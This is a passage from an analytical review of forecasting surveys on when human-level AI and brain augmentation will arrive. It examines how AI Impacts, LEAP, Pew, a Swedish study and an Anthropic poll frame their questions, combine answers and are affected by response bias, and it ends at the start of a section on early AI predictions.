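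In 2016, forecasts varied widely with where respondents had studied. The combined forecast of respondents with first degrees from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with first degrees from North America. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, people with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. The 2023 comparison groups North America with Europe and other regions, so it does not show how far the gap between Asia and North America has narrowed. The cause of these regional differences is unknown.

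This affects the headline date if people from one region are more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, says researchers who studied in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond. They made up about 39% of the respondents whose region is known, so a balanced sample would have had about 46%. Since the groups' dates are 11 years apart, correcting for this would make the headline date less than a year earlier.

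Other kinds of researcher were also under-represented. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to reply. But neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on the HLMI date, so the shortage of senior researchers probably did not distort the date much.

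Interest in the subject could be a more serious source of bias, since it is harder to look up. The survey team tried to limit it by paying respondents $50 and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey why, and two of the 12 who answered mentioned consequences they feared from this kind of research. Twelve answers from thousands of people are far too few to estimate how many researchers decline on principle.

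This evidence suggests that a question's wording and format shift the predicted date by decades, while who responds within a given pool shifts it by a few years, unless industry researchers differ from academics more than the survey could detect.

### How AI Impacts combines the answers

Each respondent supplies only three pairs of year and probability, so the survey team needs a method for turning them into one forecast. Grace and colleagues used three steps:

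1. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers. The curve comes from a family called the gamma distribution, which can have a long tail stretching into the distant future.
2. For each year, they averaged the probabilities on everyone's curves. If Fᵢ(y) is respondent i's probability of arrival by year y, the combined forecast for n respondents is F(y) = [F₁(y) + … + Fₙ(y)] ÷ n.
3. They read off the year in which F(y) reaches 50%.

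The result can differ a good deal from the median of the respondents' own median dates. Take three invented researchers, Aisha, Ben and Chloe, whose fitted curves contain these values:

| Year | Aisha | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 50% | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| 2045 | 60% | 50% | 0% | 37% |
| 2060 | 80% | 70% | 0% | 50% |
| 2100 | 95% | 90% | 10% | 65% |

Aisha's median date is 2040 and Ben's is 2045. If Chloe's is 2150, the median of the three dates is 2045, but the averaged curve does not reach 50% until 2060. Chloe's probability is still zero then, so Aisha's and Ben's probabilities have to average 75% for the group's average to reach 50%.

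Averaging the dates would be worse. The mean of the three is 2078, and if Chloe had answered "never" there would be no mean. In 2023 the AI Impacts team recorded "never" as 100 million years, so the mean raw answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Averaging probabilities limits any one sceptic's influence, so the group's forecast could still rise to 67% if Chloe said "never".

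Adamczewski objects to the team's use of a gamma distribution to fit each person's three answers. The distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't match all three. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. He judges that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. However, when he used curves that match every answer exactly, the combined forecast barely changed.

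### The 2024 reanalysis

Two of Adamczewski's other changes matter more. He treated tasks and occupations as two wordings of the same question and pooled the answers, giving each wording equal weight. He also replaced the average with the median, taking the middle respondent's probability for each year. For Aisha, Ben and Chloe, that method gives 2045.

His pooled forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The original method gives an 80% chance of HLMI by 2110 and of FAOL by 2843. The 50% date moves because of the pooling. When he analysed tasks and occupations separately with the median, he got almost the same 50% dates as the original team. Using the median mainly narrows the forecast, because it gives less weight to people with extreme views.

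AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* calls the new analysis an improvement, but Adamczewski himself has only moderate confidence that pooling is better and very low confidence that the median is better than the average. He is most confident about showing how much respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

The date of 2073 is useful mainly because it keeps readers from picking whichever result suits them. It is not a better estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. The FAOL answers may deserve more weight than the HLMI ones if the questions about particular jobs made people think harder, or less if those questions made people fixate on the most difficult job. Either way, Adamczewski's advice to report two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates, is sound.

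### Converting LEAP's dates

The LEAP panel's dates need a different adjustment because they are conditional on AGI arriving this century. To get the overall chance by a given year, multiply two of the figures that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from its experts:

chance by year y = chance before 2100 × chance by year y if it happens before 2100

With the experts' median of 80% for this century, the calculation runs as follows:

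| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 0.8 × 100% = 80% |

If the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. A headline that gives only "2050" is therefore too early as a median, and it leaves out the one-in-five chance by 2039.

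These results are approximate because multiplying two medians does not always give the median of the individual products. Imagine three panelists who give AGI a 60%, 80% and 100% chance of arriving this century. If it does arrive this century, they put the chance that it comes by 2050 at 20%, 50% and 80%, but we don't know which panelist gave which of these answers. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. If the panelists pair up as 60% with 50%, 80% with 20% and 100% with 80%, their overall chances for 2050 are 30%, 16% and 80%, with a median of 30%. If they pair up as 60% with 20%, 80% with 80% and 100% with 50%, the median is 50%. We would need the individual answers to know which case is closer to the real panel.

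### Predicting the panel's opinion

The answers to LEAP's questions about broad progress can also be hard to interpret, because panelists are predicting what the panel itself will conclude. The institute asks the questions this way because no referee can declare that AGI exists, and this lets it score and reward the forecasts later.

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and others repeated the mistake.

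Predicting a share of votes is different from giving a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%. Another expert might see a 30% chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses "rapid" and a 70% chance that nobody does. It isn't clear whether he should answer 30%, the share he expects on average, or 0%, the result he thinks most likely.

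The forum writer titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report. In the new wording, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario, according to a comment quoting it under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's announcement of the panel.

Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even "slow progress" included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee. A commenter on titotal's post argued that this baseline may be more optimistic than what panelists would have forecast if asked another way. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that "best match" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached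 that scenario. The reply is fair about what the question allows, but respondents may still have taken the three scenarios as a guide to what was plausible.

The 2026 question about AGI avoids the vote-share mistake because respondents estimate the probability that more than half the panel will agree, but that probability still measures agreement rather than the arrival of AGI.

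## When does the public expect human-level AI?

In 2018, Americans expected human-level AI about 35 years sooner than AI researchers had in a 2016 survey. In surveys from 2026, the public expected slower progress than experts did, and much slower progress than staff at one leading AI company. But the newer surveys covered narrower achievements, so they don't show that the public has changed its mind about human-level AI.

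### Early surveys

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely high-level machine intelligence was within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068 (*High-level machine intelligence*). Zhang and Dafoe then combined the answers by the method AI Impacts had used in 2016. The public's forecast reached 50% in 2026, compared with 2061 for AI researchers. Zhang and Dafoe didn't weight this combined forecast to match the US population, so it describes the people who answered rather than all Americans.

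Zhang and Dafoe used a looser definition of HLMI than AI Impacts, which might explain part of the gap. They doubt the difference matters much, partly because of a pilot survey they ran in July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The median answers were 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. They present the pilot as a test of the AI Impacts definition, but the wording they quote only requires computers to match "an average human being". That is a much lower standard than the AI Impacts definition, so the pilot can't show that a stricter definition makes no difference.

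Toby Walsh's study is better evidence that the public expected human-level AI sooner than experts did, because it surveyed both groups. The median date was 2039 among readers of a news article about AI and 2061 among experts. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave a median date of 2026, so public estimates differed between surveys even in 2018.

It is also unclear how much thought respondents put into their numbers. Someone who knows nothing about the subject might give the first year on the list about a 50% chance and then choose higher numbers for the later years. The medians of 54%, 70% and 88% fit that pattern, although they also fit a sincere belief that HLMI was close. If many people guessed this way, the public's date depended heavily on the years Zhang and Dafoe offered. Researchers could test this by giving some people a list that starts at 10 years and others one that starts at 30.

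Some respondents were probably guessing. The published figures for each year cover all 2,000 people, but 18% chose "I don't know" when the same survey asked whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity.

Respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering gave almost the same near-term answers as everyone else, with medians of 50% by 2028 and 70% by 2038. They were more doubtful about the long run, with a median of 73% by 2068.

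The AIMS surveys, which the Sentience Institute runs in the United States, ask about sentient AI, meaning AI that has feelings and experiences. The date Americans expected moved closer between 2021 and 2023, and the median answer in 2023 was only five years away. AI researchers' date for HLMI also moved closer in that period. But sentience is different from ability. A machine could do every job without feeling anything, and a chatbot that talks about its emotions could convince people it is sentient while still being bad at most jobs.

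### Most Swedes say it will never happen

A Swedish survey conducted from June to October 2024 found very different public opinion. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults and received 1,026 replies. They asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans, and whether it would lead to superintelligent machines that humans cannot control. People who answered yes then chose the period in which they expected this to happen.

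| Development | Within 10 years | 11–20 years | More than 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 71.6% |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 9.5% | 13.7% | 10.8% | 66.1% |
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 21.2% | 4.1% | 17.4% |

The surveyed Swedes who expected AI to do all jobs gave a median answer of 11 to 15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039, which is slightly earlier than the AI researchers' date of 2042. Only about a fifth of them chose more than 20 years, so the results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that Swedes expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) in more than 20 years. The typical Swede in the survey either said AI would never do all jobs or expected it to fairly soon.

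"Never" is probably too strong for what most of these people believed. The questionnaire offered only "will" and "will not", with no "don't know". Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will do all jobs would reasonably tick "will not", and Fors Connolly and colleagues would count that answer as "never", even though the person hadn't ruled it out.

The Swedish and American results are hard to compare. The median American in 2018 gave HLMI an 88% chance by 2068, while only 28% of Swedes said that AI would ever do all jobs. Swedes may be more sceptical, but the surveys also differed in the type of answer they allowed and in how much the machines had to do. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that the Swedish question resembles full automation of labour (FAOL), which AI researchers also expect much later than HLMI. They suspect that asking about jobs made their respondents more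 sceptical.

More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected machines that can do every job (28%). Both answers could be right, since a dangerous machine might be unable to do some jobs, such as plumbing, although a superintelligence could presumably design a robot to do them. Some people may have answered from a general fear of AI, without considering what each machine would need to be able to do.

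Swedes who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly gave slightly later dates for uncontrollable superintelligence. The correlation was 0.14, so self-rated knowledge accounts for only about 2% of the variation in dates. The correlation covers only the third of respondents who expected superintelligence, and there was no such link for machines that do all jobs.

Age may explain part of this small link, because older people expected superintelligence sooner and rated their knowledge lower. Adjusting for age with the published correlations reduces the link from 0.14 to about 0.09. This is a rough estimate, because the correlation between age and knowledge comes from the whole sample. Fors Connolly and colleagues also compared four personal traits with six sets of dates, and about one of these 24 comparisons would look statistically significant by chance.

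### Surveys in 2026

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used its LEAP survey to ask members of the public, experts and superforecasters when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median date was 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

The groups made similar forecasts for the near future. When the survey opened, the best model could do tasks of about 1.5 hours at that success rate. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The public therefore expected task length to double in about eight months, and then take about ten more years to grow from three hours to eight. That increase is less than one and a half doublings, so each doubling would take at least seven years.

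It would be odd for progress to slow that much, though these are medians from separate questions and may not describe any one person's view. Perhaps many people chose a number close to the current one for 2026 and a distant year for anything that sounded difficult, without working out what would happen in between.

The public also changed its mind less than the experts did about how important AI will be by 2040. Its average rating on Nate Silver's ten-level scale rose by 0.07 in nine months, to 7.25, about a third of the experts' rise.

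Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, found a much wider gap between the public and its own staff. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Anthropic in August 2026, and Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its employees. The results below come from *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, and *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, by the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid.

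| Expectation | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will carry out a scientific study on its own by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will never manage a given task | 19–40%, depending on the task | At most 2% |
| Average share of their own work AI could do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over half |

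Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells AI and, as TecnoAndroid notes, the value of AI companies depends largely on what people expect AI to do. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company. The staff figures therefore show what Anthropic's employees believe, but they are weak evidence that AI will make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The public figures are less vulnerable to this problem because an outside firm collected them.

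Some of the gap probably comes from experience with AI. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% thought that by 2030 it could do at least seven of the eight tasks in the survey, compared with 28% of those who had never used it. Among Anthropic's staff, the figure was 96%. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, an article on a Chinese technology site, says the staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before their release. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, says the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so its staff may be seeing changes that will reach everyone else later.

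TecnoAndroid doubts that better access explains the gap. If it did, the staff should also think more highly of today's AI than the public does, but about a quarter of each group thought current AI could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. They disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve, as the groups in LEAP did. Access could still matter, because people who have watched several generations of models from inside the company have seen how fast AI has improved.

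### Does the public now expect AI later than experts do?

LEAP is the best evidence that the public expects later dates than experts do, because it asked experts, superforecasters and the public the same question. The public's date was seven years later than the experts'. But the question was about software tasks on a technical benchmark that few people outside the field follow. Someone could expect AI to improve slowly at programming and still expect it to match humans in general by 2035. The institute's summary gives AGI dates only for experts and superforecasters.

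The Anthropic survey provides little evidence about how the public's expectations differ from experts', because it compares the public with employees of an AI company. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe compared the public with published AI researchers, most of whom expected a long wait. A member of the public whose views never changed could expect human-level AI sooner than those researchers did but later than Anthropic's staff do.

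Another result from the same survey is closer to a forecast of strong AI. About 10% of the public gave answers that fit the "extreme" scenario of the economic model in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, in which AI is better than people at the vast majority of knowledge work by 2030 and does nearly all of it by itself. LEAP's experts put the chance of AGI at about 20% by 2039, and presumably well below that by 2030. The comparison is loose because a share of people is not a probability, but it gives no sign that the public is more cautious than the experts.

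Experts have also brought their dates forward since 2016, so their dates could now be earlier than the public's even if the public has not become more doubtful. The best test would be to ask Americans the 2018 question again. Their combined date then was eight years away. If it still were, it would now be 2034, earlier than the researchers' date.

Public expectations may also be changing quickly. According to NDTV, Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults in September 2026, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a five-point rise in samples this large, but two surveys a month apart are not enough to establish a trend.

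Any comparison with experts also depends on what researchers do with people who have no opinion. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports an August 2024 survey of 5,410 US adults and a separate survey of AI experts. WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts* notes that, on question after question, more of the public than of the experts said they were not sure. Researchers can leave these people out and cover only those willing to guess, or make them choose a date, as the early surveys did, and mix guesses with considered forecasts.

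### Society's jobs and one's own

People often expect AI to affect other workers more than themselves. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) reported that Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but that workers did not think their own jobs would disappear.

Nearly all workers could correctly predict both that AI would destroy jobs and that they would keep their own. Most US workers in Anthropic's survey expected unemployment of no more than about 8% in 2030, according to IT之家, which gives the current rate as 4.2%. At 8%, about four more workers in every hundred would be out of work than now.

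The two beliefs are harder to combine for HLMI, whose definition includes the respondent's own work. A teacher who expects HLMI within ten years but thinks AI will never be able to teach her class has probably not applied the definition to her own job. Asking people about their own jobs therefore helps check how literally they mean an early date.

Even people who expect AI to do most of their work rarely expect to lose their jobs. The New Indian Express's *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of* describes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, who are not typical of the public. More than a third expected that AI could do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, but only 10% thought they would probably lose their jobs in that time. Anthropic's staff also expected that AI could do most of their work by 2030, yet 95% thought the company would employ more people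 within a year. Perhaps they expect to supervise AI, or to move on to work it can't do yet.

The Claude users worried more about junior colleagues than about themselves. This could be wishful thinking, but the juniors were also more worried about losing their jobs than experienced workers were. People with at least 15 years of experience thought AI could do about ten percentage points less of their work than people in their first year did. Senior work may be harder to automate, and experienced workers may also know more about what makes their jobs difficult.

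## When do experts and the public expect brain augmentation?

Nobody surveys experts regularly about brain augmentation the way AI Impacts and LEAP do about AI. A few groups of specialists have made forecasts, but each group forecast a different development. The two forecasts most directly relevant to enhancing healthy people give dates between the mid-2040s and about 2050. Neuroscientists expect whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain on a computer, much later, around 2125. In 2016, just over half of Americans expected computer chips to be routine in people's bodies by 2066, but that question was not about brains or enhancement.

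### Small improvements already exist

When brain augmentation arrives depends on how large an improvement has to be to count. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* (Cinel, Valeriani and Poli, 2019) reviews many experiments in which researchers stimulated the brain through the skull with weak electric currents or magnetic pulses. In one, participants tried to connect nine dots in a square grid with four straight lines, without lifting the pen. Nobody solved the puzzle without stimulation, but 40% of those who received it did. In other experiments, stimulation improved participants' memory for lists of words or their ability to track moving objects on a screen. Some researchers found benefits that lasted four to six weeks, though the evidence on how long benefits last is mixed.

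These methods have serious limits. Stimulation makes some people perform worse. In one study, stimulation helped people learn to spot threats faster, but only once they were familiar with the task, so the whole procedure took longer than ordinary training. Cinel and colleagues accept that even a real improvement may be too small to justify the effort, cost and risk.

If such results hold up, brain augmentation already exists in a weak form. But no device yet helps most healthy people enough to be worth using, and the forecasts are mostly about devices that would.

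Specialists also use "augmentation" to describe systems that leave the brain unchanged. In several experiments, two people made the same visual judgement while a computer estimated each person's confidence from brain signals and reaction times. The computer gave the more confident answer more weight. These pairs made up to a third fewer errors than pairs who combined their answers in the usual way. Cinel and colleagues include these experiments in their review, although neither person's own abilities improved. A forecast that counts such systems will give an earlier date than one that requires a better memory.

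### Forecasts for devices

Cinel and colleagues also drew up a roadmap because they found that existing ones included little on augmentation. They judged how developed each combination of technology and use was in 2019 and would be in 2040, on a scale from laboratory research through field tests to routine everyday use. They expected non-surgical methods to remain central, and implants to become more acceptable if their long-term risks proved minor.

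They based these judgements on each technology's progress over the previous two decades, the number of published studies and three earlier roadmaps. Publication counts are a weak guide to arrival dates, because researchers can publish on a subject for decades without producing anything people use. Their roadmap also reflects the judgement of only three specialists, so it can't show how much the field agrees.

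*One hundred years of EEG for brain and behaviour research* (Mushtaq, Welke and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey about electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In the survey, 515 specialists from 51 countries estimated when the EEG community would widely accept that each of about three dozen developments had been achieved. One was the widespread use of consumer devices "to monitor and enhance cognitive performance".

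The University of Leeds' *Will EEG be able to read your dreams?* (2024) reports that the specialists surveyed expected brain augmentation within a generation. The university, whose researchers led the survey, puts the wide use of EEG in gaming and virtual reality about 20 years away. Devices for cognitive performance come well after gaming in the published ranking, which runs from soonest to most distant, so the typical answer for them was probably 2044 or later.

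Even that date may be weak evidence of when respondents expect enhancement, because the statement combines monitoring attention with improving it. EEG only records, so a headset can monitor attention by itself but needs some form of feedback or stimulation to improve it. Dominik Welke, one of the survey's leaders, gives the example of a device that notices when a driver is falling asleep and wakes him. It would be useful, but it wouldn't enhance his mental abilities. A respondent who expected millions of people to own such alarms by 2045 could have agreed with the statement without expecting anyone to become cleverer.

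Mushtaq and colleagues let people skip any statement they felt too uncertain about, and the share who answered ranged from 37% to 88%, so the dates for some developments come only from the minority who felt confident enough to answer. Most respondents worked at universities in Europe or North America, and few were engineers, who might know more about what manufacturers can build.

The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation that collects researchers' expectations for their fields, gives dates for brain implants in *Cognitive Enhancement*. The forecast mentions patients who already play games using Neuralink implants, so it is recent, and its 25-year horizon falls around 2050.

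| Horizon | Expected implants | Expected use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10,000 electrodes in the outer layer of the brain | Better treatment of spinal cord injuries |
| 10 years | Up to 50,000 electrodes, reaching deeper areas | Pain relief and mood management |
| 25 years | Millions of electrodes, connecting to the whole brain | Cognitive enhancement, and treatment of memory loss and psychosis |

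In this forecast, patients benefit first, and healthy people benefit only once the hardware has improved enormously. To go from 10,000 electrodes to millions in 20 years, engineers would have to double the number every two to three years, which is fast for a device implanted in people's heads. According to the same forecast, new implant materials reach patients slowly because they need testing and approval, and a complete fusion of brain and computer is out of reach for the foreseeable future.

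GESDA's figure of 25 years is imprecise because it sorts expectations into three horizons, and anything researchers expect in more than ten years has to go under the 25-year horizon. Elsewhere, the same forecast gives 12 to 15 years as the earliest time for major breakthroughs in combining brains with artificial systems. Cinel and colleagues also chose 2040 before they made their predictions. Only the EEG specialists could give any number of years, so the apparent agreement on 20 to 25 years comes partly from the formats of the forecasts.

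### Emulation and the reading of memories

Neuroscientists have given much later dates for emulation. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists on how the brain stores long-term memories, conducted between August and October 2024. The respondents were 33 people who had published on the physical basis of memory (a 12% response rate) and 279 who had contributed to a leading conference on computational neuroscience (a 7% response rate).

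Zeleznikow-Johnston's team asked respondents to imagine that scientists had perfectly preserved an animal's brain by fixing its structure with chemicals and then deep cooling it. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that such a brain would still hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate for a working emulation that reproduced the animal's memories was 40%, or 62% if scientists had also recorded the activity of its brain cells before preserving it.

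Answers about the odds of decoding memories clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents gave an estimate near the median of 41%. About 70% agreed that memories consist mainly of the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections, but they disagreed about how finely a scan would have to capture them. The median is also conditional on the preservation having worked, so it is not an estimate of the chance that anyone could read the memories of a person whose brain is preserved today.

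The team then asked for the years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated a whole brain. These are the median answers:

| Brain | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Respondents chose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Anyone who expected a human emulation between about 2110 and 2137 would have chosen 2125, so the date could easily be off by more than a decade. In the AI Impacts surveys, asking for the year that matched a fixed probability produced earlier dates than asking for the probability by a fixed year. If neuroscientists answer the same way, asking them for probabilities would have given a date later than 2125.

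The survey also calls for caution because one of its three authors works at a foundation for biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later, which gives him an interest in hopeful answers. However, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for preservation had no special reason to reply. About a quarter of the respondents also quit before the end, but they resembled those who finished in age, education and publications.

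The distant date for humans is understandable, since the human brain has tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion connections. According to the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, many neuroscientists say that mapping them all and working out what they do is beyond current technology. Scientists have already mapped the brain of a fruit fly, and Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues describe a computer model based on such a map that partly reproduced the fly's feeding behaviour. Feeding is instinctive, so the model provides no evidence about whether an emulation would keep an individual's memories.

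These dates are hard to reconcile with the combined forecast of AI researchers, which gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. Machines that could do every task better than people could also do neuroscience, and it would be surprising if they needed another 83 years to emulate a human brain. The neuroscientists may expect HLMI much later, or may not have considered AI when they answered. They may also think that progress is limited by laboratory work, which HLMI might not speed up.

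Forecasts for brain emulation are a poor guide to when augmentation will arrive, because an emulation has to capture nearly everything that matters in a brain, while an implant can help by improving one process. Cinel and colleagues describe one such implant, which improves memory. It records signals in one part of the hippocampus, a region crucial for forming memories, calculates how the next part should respond, and stimulates that part accordingly. In a test with people who already had electrodes implanted because of epilepsy, it improved short-term memory by 37% and long-term memory by 35%. Its developers built it without a map of the whole brain or agreement on where memories are stored.

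Better theory could still bring augmentation closer. In *Can neurotechnology revolutionize cognitive enhancement?*, Violante and Okyere (2024) argue that neurotechnology will transform enhancement only once scientists understand more fundamentally how the brain works. If they are right, neuroscientists' disagreement about memory is a reason to expect a long wait for anything more ambitious than boosting one process.

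Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues did not ask when anyone would be able to extract memories. The EEG specialists did consider when it might be possible to read a person's long-term memories from the scalp, and they ranked this last. Some put it more than 50 years away, and many dismissed it as closer to science fiction. Their pessimism doesn't contradict the neuroscientists' 41%, because recording through the skull gives a much cruder picture than examining a preserved brain piece by piece.

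### What the public expects and what it wants

The closest thing to a public timeline comes from a Pew Research Center survey, reported in *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities*. In March 2016, Funk, Kennedy and Sciupac (2016) asked 4,726 US adults whether various things would happen "in the next 50 years, that is before the year 2066". In total, 54% said that "computer chips will be routinely embedded in our bodies" by then (11% definitely, 43% probably). Fewer expected implanted sensors that manage food and medication (48%), and more expected cures for most cancers (66%).

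The 54% is not a forecast of brain augmentation, because a chip in the body could be one in the hand that opens doors or one that monitors a heart condition. The question also had no follow-up about when the chips would arrive, so people would have said yes whether they expected them in 2020 or 2065.

In separate questions about attitudes rather than dates, Funk and colleagues asked about an implant that would make healthy people much better at concentrating and processing information. Of the respondents, 32% would want the implant, 34% were enthusiastic about the idea for society and 69% were worried, with some both enthusiastic and worried. Pew Research Center's *Americans wary of using chip implants to boost brain power* reports that a participant in one of Pew's focus groups called such implants "cosmetic surgery for the brain".

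The public was more hostile when Pew asked about brain implants again in 2021. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* reports that 56% thought widespread use of brain chips to process information faster and more accurately would be a bad idea for society, while 13% thought it would be a good idea. For themselves, 78% would not want a chip and 20% would. The share who wanted an implant appears to have fallen by 12 points in five years, but the two surveys described the implant differently, which may explain some of the fall.

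People can dislike brain chips because they expect them to spread. In a 2021 Pew survey, 60% of Americans thought that if the chips did spread, most people would feel pressure to get one. Respondents could also approve of implants without expecting enhancement, as 77% favoured implants that would help paralysed people move and 64% favoured using them to treat mental decline in old age.

Attitudes could still affect when augmentation arrives, because companies need customers for a device meant for healthy people. In 2016, 47% of Americans thought it appropriate to use an implant to keep people at their own mental peak, but only 30% thought it appropriate to use one to raise them far above any known human. In 2021, 53% said brain chips would be more acceptable if they did not require surgery. These results suggest that people would buy a modest device worn on the head sooner than a powerful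 implant.

These opinions may change, since most people have barely considered the subject. In 2016, 61% had heard nothing about the idea of brain chips for healthy people, and in 2021 only 5% had heard a lot. Pew Research Center points out that many people once saw early cars and smartphones as unnecessary luxuries.

### Predictions that have come due

The specialists' forecasts are too recent to check, but company leaders made bolder ones in 2017. That April, Elon Musk, a co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, told the blogger Tim Urban that people without disabilities would be able to use brain implants in about eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on how well the implants worked in disabled people. He hoped to have a product for severe brain injuries on the market in about four years.

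Neuralink's medical product is well behind schedule. The company implanted its first patient in January 2024, almost three years after Musk had hoped to be selling a device, and by its own count 12 people had implants in September 2025. *Beyond human limits*, a 2025 paper on the ethics of human enhancement, still calls the company's technology experimental.

Musk's forecast for use by healthy people falls between spring 2025 and spring 2027. No such use occurred in the first half of that period, and in September 2025 Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, spoke of a healthy person receiving an implant in about three or four years, which would be 2028 or 2029. For Musk's forecast to come true, Neuralink would have to beat Seo's estimate by at least a year.

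Facebook set itself an even tighter deadline, also in April 2017. It planned to show within two years that a system could decode speech from brain activity at 100 words a minute, and it wanted to build this into a headset that needed no surgery. In 2021 it stopped work on the headset and turned to a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm.

Both companies were trying to attract staff and attention, so their two missed dates show little about how well independent specialists forecast. The reasons for the delays are more informative. Surgeons have to open the skull to place an implant like Neuralink's, and a paralysed patient has far more to gain from the implant than a healthy person facing the same risk. Regulators therefore have good reason to require years of safe use in patients before they consider anyone else. Facebook avoided surgery but had to work with much weaker signals as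 a result.

Implants have restored a growing number of lost functions. By 2016, hundreds of thousands of deaf or hard-of-hearing people had cochlear implants, and thousands of people with Parkinson's disease had electrodes to help control their movements, according to the Pew Research Center. In April 2016, researchers in Ohio reported that an implant had let a paralysed man move his right hand and fingers again. By 2021, another team had used an implant to turn a paralysed patient's thoughts into text with very high accuracy. Neuralink's patients can control a virtual hand and play computer games.

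None of these uses raised a healthy person's abilities above normal. In its March 2022 report on the 2021 survey, the Pew Research Center said that devices that connect to the nervous system were being used and developed only for people with a medical need. The memory implant comes closest to augmentation, because people remembered more with it than without it. But they had epilepsy, which often damages memory, so the test doesn't show whether the implant would improve a healthy memory.

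## How have old long-range predictions of human-level AI turned out?

The most famous early predictions of human-level AI were wrong by decades. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, expected machines to match people within about a generation of 1960, which would have been before 2000. Many of their colleagues were less optimistic. In a 1972 poll of computer scientists, the median answer was 50 years. About half of the dates published by 2012 are still in the future, so it is too early to say whether those forecasters did better.

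### The confident predictions of 1957–1970

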